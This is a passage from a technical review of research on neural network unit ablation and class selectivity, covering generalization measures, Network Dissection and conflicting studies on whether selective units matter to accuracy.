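| 20% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 12.5% |
| 80% | 51.2% |

Training with 20% dropout would rarely expose a weakness in this arrangement, but removing 80% of the units would destroy about half the stored information.

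The test used digit networks trained with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, on either true labels or fully shuffled ones. Dropout made the shuffled labels harder to memorize. Training took longer, and higher dropout fractions led to worse solutions. Both kinds of network lost little accuracy as long as the fraction of units ablated did not exceed the dropout fraction used in training. Soon after that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than those trained on true labels. Among the networks trained on true labels, the dropout fraction made little difference to robustness. These results fit the copying argument, although the experiment measured only accuracy, not whether the networks contained copies.

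Batch normalization had a broader effect, making CIFAR-10 networks consistently and substantially more robust to cumulative ablation. Morcos and colleagues proposed that batch normalization may improve generalization partly by discouraging reliance on single directions. The comparison, with four networks of each kind, can't establish that mechanism. Batch normalization changes many things about a network, including the typical size of its activations, so greater robustness and better generalization could be separate effects.

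### Later comparisons of generalization measures

By 2019, researchers had proposed dozens of quantities to predict how well a network generalizes, most of them tested on only a few networks. Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 of these quantities on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They did not include unit ablation or cite the DeepMind paper, but two of their warnings apply directly to that paper. First, conclusions from networks trained on shuffled labels may not carry over to normal training, because shuffling changes the dataset artificially. Second, when an experimenter varies only one or two training settings, a measure may correlate with generalization only because a setting affects both.

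To guard against the second problem, they varied seven settings, with three values for each, and trained every network until it reached the same training loss. They then scored each measure by Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. They also calculated τ among networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results. A measure that reflected only a network's depth, for example, would score 0.362 across all the networks but 0.11 on the single-setting average.

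The best measures overall were based on *sharpness*, which is how much disturbing the network's weights raises the training loss. The best of these used a search for the most harmful disturbance, scaled to the size of each weight. It scored 0.484 across all networks and 0.516 on the single-setting average. A similar measure with random disturbances scored 0.365 and 0.315. Morcos and colleagues had already noted that if a network's loss is flat around its trained weights, disturbing a single direction should have little effect.

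Sharpness and ablation measure different things, however. In a network with the max(0, ·) activation, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This rescaling may change how much damage is done by adding noise of a fixed size to the weights, but it doesn't change the damage done by setting the unit to zero. Sharpness's success in predicting generalization therefore makes the ablation result more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

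A closer test came from Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, who removed weights instead of units. Their measure, prunability, is the smallest fraction of weights a network can keep before its training loss rises by more than 10%. They calculated it for 324 CIFAR-10 networks that varied in width, depth, dropout fraction, data augmentation (the use of altered copies of the training images) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). These are their values of Kendall's τ:

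| Measure | All networks | Only dropout varied | Average over single settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the smallest weights | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Removing random weights | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Random noise on the weights | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Normalized margins | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

Robustness to removal clearly predicted generalization across the whole set of networks, and did so better than robustness to noise. But much of its predictive power came from dropout. When only weight decay or only data augmentation varied, the correlations between robustness to weight removal and generalization were close to zero. Dropout tends to improve both, so it could produce a correlation without any direct link between them. Kuhn and colleagues also tested statistically for such a link and concluded from the low score that a direct causal connection was somewhat less likely. Their networks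 did not vary in learning rate, so the study cannot show how much learning rate contributed to the 2018 results.

Normalized margins, the best predictor in the table, suggest another explanation for why memorizing networks break easily. A margin measures how far a training image is from the point where the network would change its answer. If a network fits shuffled labels with only narrow margins, almost any disturbance will produce errors, whether from removing units or adding noise. A small area under the ablation curve would then reflect narrow margins rather than the number of directions in use.

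Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020) organized a competition, described in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, for measures that predict generalization. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021) used the competition's 550 networks to test an approach much like the ablation curve. They plotted training accuracy against the strength of a disturbance and summarized the curve with an area-based score. Some pairs of networks had the same accuracy under the strongest disturbance but had lost accuracy at different rates as the disturbance grew. The score captured this difference, which a single measurement missed.

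Schiff and colleagues predicted generalization best by blending each training image with another, which worked better than Gaussian noise. They scored each measure by how much it adds to what can be predicted from the training settings alone. Blending two images from the same class scored 21.4 on average, about equal to the winning entry. The score fell to 8.3 when they blended the outputs of the network's first layer instead of the images. Blending first-layer outputs for images from different classes did better on some network designs, so the most predictive disturbance depends on the network.

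None of these large comparisons tested the area under the unit-ablation curve, but smaller studies have used cumulative ablation. *Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (2021) removes units in order of activity, once starting with the most active and once starting with the least active, and estimates generalization from the two curves. *AL2* (2020), which proposes an additional training loss based on a network's activations, uses the area under the ablation curve to check whether the new loss improves generalization. The areas mostly agreed with the paper's other tests. But in one comparison between networks trained with dropout, the network with the additional loss had the larger area during a period of training when both networks performed about equally well.

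## What it means for a unit to be selective

An ablation curve treats all of a network's units alike, so an experimenter who wants to find out whether selective units matter more than the others first has to rank the units by selectivity. The researchers in this dispute ranked them by different properties.

If a unit in a scene classifier is active wherever a picture shows a tree, it is selective for a visual concept. It is much less selective for an output class, because trees appear in parks, orchards, ski resorts and many other scenes that the network has to tell apart. A unit nearer the input might be selective for a low-level feature such as vertical edges, and would be active on tree trunks, door frames and lamp posts. A unit that is active only on ski resorts is selective for a class, even if nobody can name what it responds to in the pictures.

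Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes. They noted that a class is a highly abstract feature, so their results might extend to other features, but they did not test this. The MIT researchers had mostly worked with visual concepts.

### The class selectivity index

Morcos and colleagues adapted their measure from neuroscience. They average a unit's activation over all the test images of each class, after averaging over positions if the unit is a feature map. If *μ*_max is the highest class mean and *μ*_rest is the mean over all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

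(*μ*_max − *μ*_rest) / (*μ*_max + *μ*_rest).

The index is 0 if the unit has the same average activation for every class, and 1 if it is active for one class only. It always lies in this range because activations that have passed through max(0, ·) are never negative. For a dead unit, which is never active, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Morcos and colleagues assign such units an index of 0. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, get the same result by adding a tiny constant to the denominator.

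Suppose a unit is equally active on every image of *k* classes out of *K*, and silent on the rest. Its index is then (*K* − *k*)/(*K* + *k* − 2). With ten classes, a unit that responds to five of them scores 5/13, or 0.38. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a unit that responds to a hundred of them scores 0.82. A tree detector that responded to 100 of 365 scene classes would score 0.57. A given value of the index therefore means something different on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet.

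The index uses only averages, so it also doesn't measure how reliably a unit responds. A unit that outputs 1 on one in ten cat pictures and 0 on everything else has a mean of 0.1 for cats and 0 for the other classes, so it scores 1. A unit that outputs 1 on every cat picture and 0 on everything else gets the same score. A constant background level lowers the index, so a unit that outputs 5 for cats and 4 for everything else scores only 1/9, even though it separates cats perfectly.

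### Information about the class

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that their index is an imperfect measure of the information in a unit, since a unit with a little information about every class would score low. They therefore repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much the unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class:

*I*(*A*; *C*) = *H*(*C*) − *H*(*C* | *A*).

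Here *H*(*C*) is the uncertainty about the class before the activation *A* is known, and *H*(*C* | *A*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits. With ten equally frequent classes, *H*(*C*) is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. If a unit is active on every cat picture and nothing else, its activity identifies the class in a tenth of cases. In the other nine tenths, nine classes remain possible, which leaves log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 2.85 bits, so the unit carries 0.47 bits, the most that a unit responding to a single class can carry.

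Now take the unit that responds equally to five classes. Whether it is active or silent, five classes remain possible, so it always removes exactly one bit. The unit with the lower index carries more than twice as much information. The mismatch is wider still for a unit that has a different activation for each class, from 1.0 for the first up to 1.9 for the tenth:

| When the unit is active | Selectivity index | Information about the class |
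|---|---|---|
| On every cat picture, nothing else | 1 | 0.47 bits |
| On one in ten cat pictures, nothing else | 1 | 0.03 bits |
| Equally on every picture from five classes | 0.38 | 1 bit |
| On every picture, at one of ten levels that identifies the class | 0.15 | 3.32 bits |

In a real network, activations vary within each class and would blur ten such closely spaced levels. Even so, the two measures can move in opposite directions in practice. When Morcos and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without batch normalization, the networks with it had much lower class selectivity and higher mutual information. Batch normalization apparently leads each feature map to carry information about several classes, whereas networks trained without it have many maps devoted to one class.

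A unit can also be selective for particular images without being selective for a class. *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (Kanda and colleagues, 2020) studies stimulus selectivity, which is high when a unit responds to only a small fraction of images. The paper found relatively sharp stimulus selectivity in fc6 and fc7, two fully connected layers near the output. A unit that responded to 1% of the images in every class would have high stimulus selectivity but a class selectivity index of 0. Amjad and colleagues use another measure, Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which is based on the class that changes the distribution of a unit's activations most.

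### Matching units to visual concepts

None of these measures can identify a tree detector in a network whose classes are scenes. That requires images in which someone has marked the trees. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled such a collection, called Broden, from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to the entire image. A single pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black".

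Their procedure treats each feature map as an attempt to outline a concept:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions across all the images.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, filling in values between the original grid points, and keep the region above the threshold.
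4. Compare this region with the region labelled for each concept.
5. Give the unit the label of the concept that it matches best, provided the match is good enough.

Step 4 uses intersection over union, or IoU. If *M* is the region where the unit is active in an image and *L* is the region labelled with the concept, then

IoU = Σ |*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ |*M* ∪ *L*|,

where the bars count pixels and the sums run over all images that have labels of the relevant type. If a unit's active regions cover 500 pixels, beds cover 1,500, and 300 pixels belong to both, the union is 1,700 pixels and the IoU is 0.18. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04. To describe a whole layer, they count the different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten lamp units add only one to the total.

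A cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share about 8% of their area. It is still far above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.0025. The fixed activation threshold also limits the score. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when every active pixel lies inside the concept. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors in every network but not how the networks ranked.

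They checked the labels against human judgement, using AlexNet trained on scenes. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the image patches that activated a unit most and decided whether a phrase described most of them. Some of the phrases came from people and others from the automatic procedure. The percentages below cover only units for which people had agreed on a description:

| Convolutional layer | Units with an agreed description | Human phrases accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
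|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

In the fifth layer, the workers accepted the automatic label for about 138 of the 256 units, or just over half. A longer account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorts the described units by type. In the first layer, 36 of the 57 described units responded to colours and 19 to textures. In the fifth, 114 of the 194 responded to objects and only 12 to colours. Morcos and colleagues found that class selectivity also increases with depth, so the two measures agree on this point.

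Bau and colleagues updated the procedure in their 2020 study, replacing the human outlines with those of a separate segmentation network, using 1,825 concepts and raising the share of active positions to 1%. Among the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 scene classifier, they found detectors for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

These counts depend on which concepts the dataset contains, as the 2017 papers acknowledge. A unit that responds consistently to something outside the dataset's vocabulary still scores badly, so a low score may only mean that the dataset lacks the right concept. *Shape or Texture* (2021) compares Network Dissection with another way of estimating what units encode, but only on texture because, as the paper points out, Broden has no concepts for shapes.

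Training conditions changed the counts too. Bau and colleagues found markedly fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalization, although it was slightly more accurate (50.5% compared with 50.0%). Morcos and colleagues later found a similar drop in class selectivity. However, networks with more kinds of object detector tended to provide better features for recognizing human actions. Morcos and colleagues suggested that depth and size might explain this correlation, because deeper networks have more selective units and larger networks have more units of every sort. The 2017 data already contained an exception to the trend, in which the best features for recognizing actions came from a network trained on ImageNet that had fewer kinds of object detector than the same design trained on scenes.

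### Rotating the units

Finding a tree unit doesn't show that units are special. A layer's activations form a vector with one coordinate per unit, and a researcher could just as well examine any other direction in that space. Szegedy and others reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units looked as meaningful as the units themselves. If this is generally true, labelling units is arbitrary, because almost any direction could be given a label.

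Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet. They applied a random rotation *Q* to the activation vector *f*(*x*), then dissected the resulting mixtures the same way as the units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations reduced it by less, with larger rotations causing larger drops. Ten complete rotations of each of two other AlexNets, one for scenes and one for objects, also reduced the number.

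Rotation destroys no information. A network that first undoes the rotation, computing *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) from the rotated vector *r*, where *g* is the rest of the original network, gives the same answer as the original for every image. The later layers can also learn to use rotated activations directly. Zhou and colleagues froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier with an accuracy of 50.3% and retrained the layers after them from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. So a network can do nearly as well without the original axes, even though they are much easier to label than random ones.

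The experiment may also explain why earlier researchers missed the difference. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated a rotated direction looked as consistent as those for a unit. The difference appeared only in the IoU, which is computed over the whole dataset. A few top images are a poor test of selectivity, because the most extreme examples along many directions will have something in common.

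However, random mixtures are an easy standard to beat. The experiment doesn't rule out that some carefully chosen mixtures match concepts better than any unit. It also doesn't show that the network relies on its interpretable axes. In their 2018 reply, Zhou and colleagues ablated rotated directions, which was a way to test that.

### Selectivity for edges

Orientation selectivity, the property that Hubel and Wiesel studied, concerns much simpler patterns. The usual test shows a neuron gratings of parallel stripes at different angles and records its response to each, as the authors of *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* do for artificial neurons. A common summary is circular variance,

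*V* = 1 − |Σ *r_k* e^(2i*θ_k*)| / Σ *r_k*,

where *r_k* is the response to stripes at angle *θ_k*. It is 0 for a neuron that responds at one angle only and 1 for a neuron that responds equally at all angles. (The factor of 2 is there because stripes turned by 180 degrees look the same.) The measure involves no classes at all. The sparse coding paper trained three kinds of network on a million patches of natural images, without class labels, and all three learned oriented filters. The degree of selectivity depended on the kind of network, with sparse coding, in which neurons compete to represent each patch, producing the sharpest tuning.

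A unit that responds only to vertical edges is perfectly selective for orientation, but its class selectivity index can be close to 0 because most classes of photograph contain some vertical edges. The findings of Morcos and colleagues therefore leave open whether such units matter. Jumpei Ukita studied this question in 2018 and, according to Leavitt and Morcos, found that convolutional networks whose units were more selective for orientation tended to generalize better. He also found that ablating units with high orientation selectivity reduced accuracy more than ablating units with little.

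Leavitt and Morcos accept this as evidence that some kinds of selectivity matter, but stress that an edge is far less abstract than a class. The result fits how these networks work, because later layers build on edges whatever the class of the image. It doesn't establish that the sharp tuning itself helps. Units that have learned little, like the four in the digit network of Meyes and colleagues that hardly changed during training, may be weakly tuned, and removing them may do little harm. Such units would make the selective ones look important by comparison.

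### How selective are the selective units?

Gale and colleagues (2019) raised a separate objection, to the measures themselves. In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, they compared four measures on AlexNet, including the class selectivity index and precision. Precision, which Zhou and colleagues had used in 2014, is the share of a unit's most activating images that belong together. The strictest measure, localist selectivity, requires every image of one class to activate the unit more than any image of another class does. Gale and colleagues found no unit in AlexNet that met this standard, although earlier work had found such units in recurrent networks, which process sequences. They concluded that precision and the index make units look far more selective than they are.

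ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class. If the 60 images that most activate a unit all show monarch butterflies, the unit's precision is 100%, but those images are only 5% of the butterflies, and the measure does not depend on the rest. Now suppose a unit outputs 1 for half of the butterfly pictures and 2% of all other pictures, and 0 for the rest. Its selectivity index is (0.5 − 0.02)/(0.5 + 0.02), or 0.92. But it is active on 600 butterfly pictures and roughly 24,000 others, so about 98% of the pictures that activate it show something else.

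A follow-up, *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020), added Network Dissection and standard signal-detection measures to the comparison. The signal-detection measures include the hit rate, the share of a class's images that activate the unit, and the false-alarm rate, the share of other images that do. Informedness is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, and it is 0.48 for the butterfly unit above. Even the units that scored highest on the other measures had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both, so Gale and colleagues rejected the term "object detector" for units in the hidden layers.

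Whether a unit counts as selective depends on how many false alarms one allows. Bau and colleagues (2020) tested a unit in their scene network that matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. They used it to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998, classifying an image as an airplane when the unit's peak activation passed a threshold. The unit's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%. That is an informedness of 0.71, which is impressive for a network that never had a label for airplanes. But airplanes are so rare in ImageNet that, if the unit made errors at the same rate on both groups, only about one in 85 of the images it picked out would show an airplane.

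The DeepMind researchers seem not to have replied directly. Leavitt and Morcos cite Gale and colleagues but keep the index because it resembles other widely used measures, is easy to compute and is differentiable. They needed a differentiable measure to train networks for or against selectivity. They also checked that this training affected precision in the same way, which shows that their results don't depend on one formula. But Gale and colleagues consider precision inflated too, so the check doesn't address their criticism.

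Ablation studies compare units with one another, so an index that overstated every unit's selectivity by a similar amount would affect them little. Errors in the ranking are more serious. A unit that responds to one cat picture in ten, and to nothing else, has the highest possible index, yet removing it can affect only a few images. Enough units like that would make selective units in general seem unimportant. Dead units distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because they score 0 and removing them does no damage.

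Other ways of ranking units have similar problems. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's activations to see what information they contain. Probes rank highly selective units as the most important. The researchers tested that ranking by ablation and rejected it as a guide to what the network relies on. Lado (2025) compared a broad range of measures of face selectivity and found that they agreed poorly with rankings of units by the damage their removal caused. Lado also notes that untrained networks contain units selective for particular categories. Selectivity can therefore arise by chance from random weights.

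## Whether selective units matter more to overall accuracy

If a network relies mainly on its class-selective units, removing one of them should do more damage than removing a unit with no clear preference. Morcos and colleagues tested this by removing units one at a time and comparing the damage with each unit's selectivity index. In one network, the damage was almost unrelated to selectivity, and in another, removing selective units did less damage than removing the others. They concluded that selective units may even be harmful, and that methods that focus on them may be misleading.

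### Selectivity and the rise in test loss

The networks had learned true labels, so Morcos and colleagues could score them on test images. They set a single unit to zero and recorded how much the test loss rose, which registers effects too small to alter any answer. They then compared the rise in loss with the unit's selectivity, using Spearman's rank correlation for the first two networks:

| Dataset | Network | Selectivity and rise in loss |
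|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fully connected, two hidden layers of 128 units | Correlation of 0.095 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, 11 layers with 2,816 feature maps | Correlation of −0.428 |
| ImageNet | Residual, 50 layers | Selective maps no more important than others |

The MNIST coefficient is close to zero. Squared, it shows that selectivity accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the ranks, and many highly selective units had hardly any effect when removed. On CIFAR-10, the coefficient is negative, so removing a more selective feature map tended to do less damage. Selectivity accounts for 18% of the variation there and helps to predict a map's importance, but in the opposite direction from what the early work on cat neurons would suggest.

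Morcos and colleagues also examined each layer of the two convolutional networks separately and found that almost all of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In the later layers, where class selectivity is highest, they found no relationship. In all three networks, removing a unit from an early layer did more damage than removing one from a late layer.

The negative link in early layers may arise because later layers depend heavily on edge detectors, which have low class selectivity. A more selective early unit might respond to the blue of sky and water, which is common in pictures of airplanes and ships but less useful for telling cats from dogs.

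Zhou and colleagues at MIT confirmed the basic result by removing single units from three convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Each removal lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, and removing units with higher class selectivity tended to lower it less. The same was true of units that matched a visual concept more closely, so the finding is not limited to selectivity for classes.

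### Checks with information and filter weights

Morcos and colleagues repeated the comparison with mutual information, in case the selectivity index had missed important units. Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of a unit's importance to accuracy, although the results were slightly less consistent, with some relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

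Researchers who prune networks had found that the L1 norm of a filter (the sum of the absolute values of its weights) predicts how much damage removing it does. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that if selectivity also predicted damage, it should correlate with the norm. Selectivity and the norm were uncorrelated on ImageNet and negatively correlated on CIFAR-10.

This check is weaker than the direct comparison because two good predictors of the same thing need not be correlated with each other. If selectivity and the norm each had a correlation of 0.7 with the damage, the correlation between them could still be as low as 0.7² − (1 − 0.7²) = −0.02.

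The norm does support a more modest point in their appendix, that some units matter more than others and that properties other than selectivity may predict which. Zhou and colleagues found the same in their scene network, where the norm was the only attribute they tested that was associated with a larger drop in overall accuracy. Barrett and colleagues also list the sum of absolute weights among the best indicators of a feature map's importance.

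The lower class selectivity of networks with batch normalization also led Morcos and colleagues to ask whether highly selective maps are of any benefit.

### From "no more important" to "harmful" and "misleading"

Their argument has five steps:

1. Removing a selective unit raises the test loss no more than removing an unselective one.
2. Class selectivity is therefore a poor guide to a unit's importance.
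3. Batch normalization, which helps networks to perform well, lowers class selectivity.
4. Highly selective units may therefore be harmful to performance.
5. Methods that explain a network through its selective units, or through the image that most excites a unit, may therefore be misleading.

Judging a unit's importance from the measured losses assumes that importance is the damage done by removing that unit alone, averaged over all classes. This test can miss a unit's contribution if other units compensate for its removal. Averaging can also hide damage to particular classes, which was the main objection of Zhou and colleagues.

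Even if the measure is fair, it gives little support to the claim that selective units do harm. A unit does harm only if the network performs better without it, and a correlation between selectivity and importance can't establish that. For example, if removing any selective unit raises the loss by 1% and removing any unselective unit raises it by 3%, selectivity and importance are negatively correlated even though every selective unit helps the network.

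Batch normalization improves performance and lowers selectivity, but these could be separate effects, so this evidence doesn't show that selectivity harms performance. Morcos and colleagues suggested only that it might, and wrote that further work would have to determine whether selectivity is harmful or helpful.

A catalogue of selective units would be incomplete even if they were just as important as other units, so the warning about misleading methods doesn't depend on their being less important. But if they are equally important, they are also as worthwhile to study as any others. The warning also applies to searches for the image that most excites a unit. Such searches also work on units that detect edges and textures, and Morcos and colleagues cautioned that their own results might not extend to those features.

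Work in other settings also supports the distinction between what a unit responds to and what happens when someone changes it. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) cites the DeepMind result in a study of speckle, a grainy corruption found in radar images. Restoring 36 speckle-selective neurons did not improve the network's reconstruction of the images.

DeepMind's blog post was worded less carefully than the paper. Morcos and Barrett wrote there that interpretable neurons are "no more important than confusing neurons", and described interpretable neurons as those active only for images of one category, such as cats. But a tree detector in a scene network is also easy to interpret, and the experiments had not tested such units as a group. The post omits the paper's caveat about features, though it also omits the suggestion that selective units are harmful.

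Eight months later, Barrett and colleagues wrote that there was "little relationship" between class selectivity and importance, and that a network's critical units were just as likely to be ambiguously tuned as clearly tuned. In their experiments, this mostly held, although on CIFAR-10 the critical units tended to be less selective.

### Deleting selective units from AlexNet and VGG-19

Kanda and colleagues, neuroscientists at Osaka University, provided more direct evidence about harm in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*. They deleted units one at a time from two ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19, and measured the percentage change in loss. They concentrated on layers fc6 and fc7, which have 4,096 units each. Their selectivity index has the same form as that of Morcos and colleagues.

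On average, deleting a unit made the network slightly worse. The median rise in loss was 0.053% for AlexNet's fc6 and 0.064% for its fc7, and about half that for VGG-19. But the more selective the unit, the smaller the rise tended to be:

| Layer | Correlation in AlexNet | Correlation in VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| fc6 | −0.43 | −0.32 |
| fc7 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Results were similar for their measure of stimulus selectivity and for most of the convolutional layers. The exceptions were the last convolutional layer in each network and one early layer of VGG-19.

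Deleting some selective units lowered the loss. Deleting one AlexNet unit with an index of 0.96 lowered it by 0.051%, while deleting another with an index of 0.71 raised it by 0.293%. Improvement was not the typical outcome, although Kanda and colleagues summarize their result as a slight improvement from deleting selective units. In AlexNet's fc6, deletion lowered the loss for 597 of the roughly 2,048 units with above-median selectivity, so even by this test fewer than a third of the selective units were harmful. Deleting these 597 units raised the loss on their preferred categories and lowered it on the others.

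The choice of images also limits the result. Of the 50 images available in each category, the researchers used only the five that the networks recognized best. AlexNet classified 99.4% of the chosen images correctly, compared with 56.5% of the full set. The loss on such easy images is already small, and a 0.05% change in it may be a poor guide to performance on harder ones.

Kanda and colleagues then tested whether a layer would do better with only unselective units. They deleted many units together and varied the proportions of selective and unselective units while keeping the number of units at 1,000. The loss rose by more than 1,000%, so they measured top-5 accuracy instead. Layers with a mixture of both kinds did better than layers with only one. If selective units were simply harmful, accuracy should have been highest without them.

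"Unselective" is a relative term here, and Kanda and colleagues suggest calling these units "relatively non-selective". The researchers divided the units at the median index, about 0.90. With 1,000 categories, a unit that responds equally to 54 of them and to nothing else has an index of 0.90, and the unit with an index of 0.71 is like one that responds equally to 170. The experiment therefore compares narrow tuning with somewhat broader tuning, and shows that a layer benefits from both.

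### How pooling the layers can reverse a correlation

Units in deeper layers tend to be more selective, and removing one tends to do less damage. A ranking of all the units in a network therefore compares selective units from late layers with unselective ones from early layers. Amjad and colleagues argued that this could explain why selective units seemed unimportant.

They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, on FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 networks for each setting. They recorded only whether each unit was on or off for an image and ranked the units by mutual information and by Kullback-Leibler selectivity, which is

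max over *y* of Σ *P*(*t* | *y*) log₂ [*P*(*t* | *y*) / *P*(*t*)],

where *t* is the unit's state (on or off) and *y* is a class. The sum measures how much the unit's behaviour on one class differs from its behaviour on all images, and the measure takes the class for which this difference is largest. It can disagree sharply with the selectivity index, as these examples with ten equally common classes show:

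| When the unit is active | Selectivity index | Kullback-Leibler selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| On every cat picture, nothing else | 1 | 3.32 bits |
| On one in ten cat pictures, nothing else | 1 | 0.21 bits |
| On every picture except cats | 0.06 | 3.32 bits |
| Equally on every picture from five classes | 0.38 | 1 bit |

The Kullback-Leibler measure gives a low score to a unit that rarely fires and a high score to one that is inactive only for images of cats.

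Amjad and colleagues removed units cumulatively, starting with the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked, and compared the errors with those from random removal. When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing those with the least mutual information did more damage than random removal. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights and large in networks trained with dropout. Units with high mutual information therefore seemed to matter less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported. The pooled result for Kullback-Leibler selectivity was less clear, because removing the least selective units did slightly less damage than random removal on MNIST but not on FashionMNIST.

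Ranking the units within each layer instead showed a generally positive link. In networks with ReLU activations, removing units with high mutual information or high selectivity usually did more damage than removing units at random, and removing those with low values usually did less. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

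A network with two layers of three units shows how this can happen:

| Layer | Unit | Selectivity | Rise in loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.1 | 5% |
| 1 | B | 0.2 | 6% |
| 1 | C | 0.3 | 7% |
| 2 | D | 0.6 | 1% |
| 2 | E | 0.7 | 2% |
| 2 | F | 0.8 | 3% |

Within each layer, a more selective unit always matters more to overall accuracy, so the rank correlation between selectivity and importance is +1. Across all six units it is −0.54, because every unit in the second layer is more selective and less important than every unit in the first. The pooled correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between the layers. Testing whether selectivity itself goes with importance requires comparing units at the same depth.

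Cumulative removal makes the problem worse. Removing half of these units, starting with the least selective, removes the whole first layer and leaves the second with no information for telling images apart. Something similar happened in the MNIST networks trained with dropout, where most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit, and accuracy collapsed as the number of removed units approached 100, the size of the first layer.

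The evidence for a positive link within layers also has weaknesses. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, only about 70 of the 250 units were active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest had almost no effect. The inactive units alone would produce a positive link, even if selectivity made no difference among the active ones. In the second layer of the FashionMNIST networks, removing the least selective units first did more damage than random removal, contrary to the general pattern. The link was also weak in networks with sigmoid activation functions, and Amjad and colleagues called their results inconclusive for networks trained with batch normalization.

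They also pointed out that a unit can matter even if it carries no information about the class by itself. Suppose two units are each on for half of the images, independently of each other, and an image belongs to class 1 when exactly one of them is on and to class 2 otherwise. Each unit is on equally often for both classes, so its class selectivity and its mutual information with the class are zero. Together the two units determine the class, and removing either reduces accuracy to 50%. A search that ranks units by any measure of single-unit selectivity would miss both.

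### What remains after splitting by layer

Simpson's paradox does not invalidate the DeepMind result, because Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers of their two convolutional networks separately. They found a negative correlation between selectivity and importance in early layers and none in later ones, so pooling the layers could not have hidden a positive correlation within them. The paradox could still apply to their MNIST network, for which they reported only the pooled coefficient of 0.095. That network is also the most similar to those of Amjad and colleagues.

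The negative correlations that Kanda and colleagues found in fc6 and fc7 can't result from pooling either, since each comes from a single layer. A later experiment by Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, reported in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), had more mixed results. They trained ten 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet and removed channels from one module (a block of several layers) at a time. Removing the most selective channels first did less damage than removing channels at random in the first three of the four modules, but more damage in the last.

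| Experiment | Network | How units were removed | Selective units in early layers | Selective units in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet | Singly | Matter less | Matter about the same |
| Kanda and colleagues | AlexNet and VGG-19 | Singly | Mostly matter less | Matter less in fc6, slightly less in fc7 |
| Amjad and colleagues | Fully connected, max(0, ·) activation | Cumulatively | Mostly matter more | Mostly matter more |
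| Ranadive and colleagues | Residual, ImageNet | Cumulatively | Matter less | Matter more |

Differences in depth within the first module are unlikely to explain Ranadive and colleagues' results for it. Its later layers were less selective than its earlier ones, so depth should have made the selective channels seem more important.

Leavitt and Morcos describe the conflict with Amjad and colleagues as one between single and cumulative ablation, and suggest that redundancy makes single ablations hard to interpret. But the method of removal can't fully explain the conflict, because Amjad and colleagues also used cumulative ablation for their pooled rankings and got results like those of Morcos and colleagues. Ranadive and colleagues also used cumulative ablation and found that selective units mattered less in most of their network.

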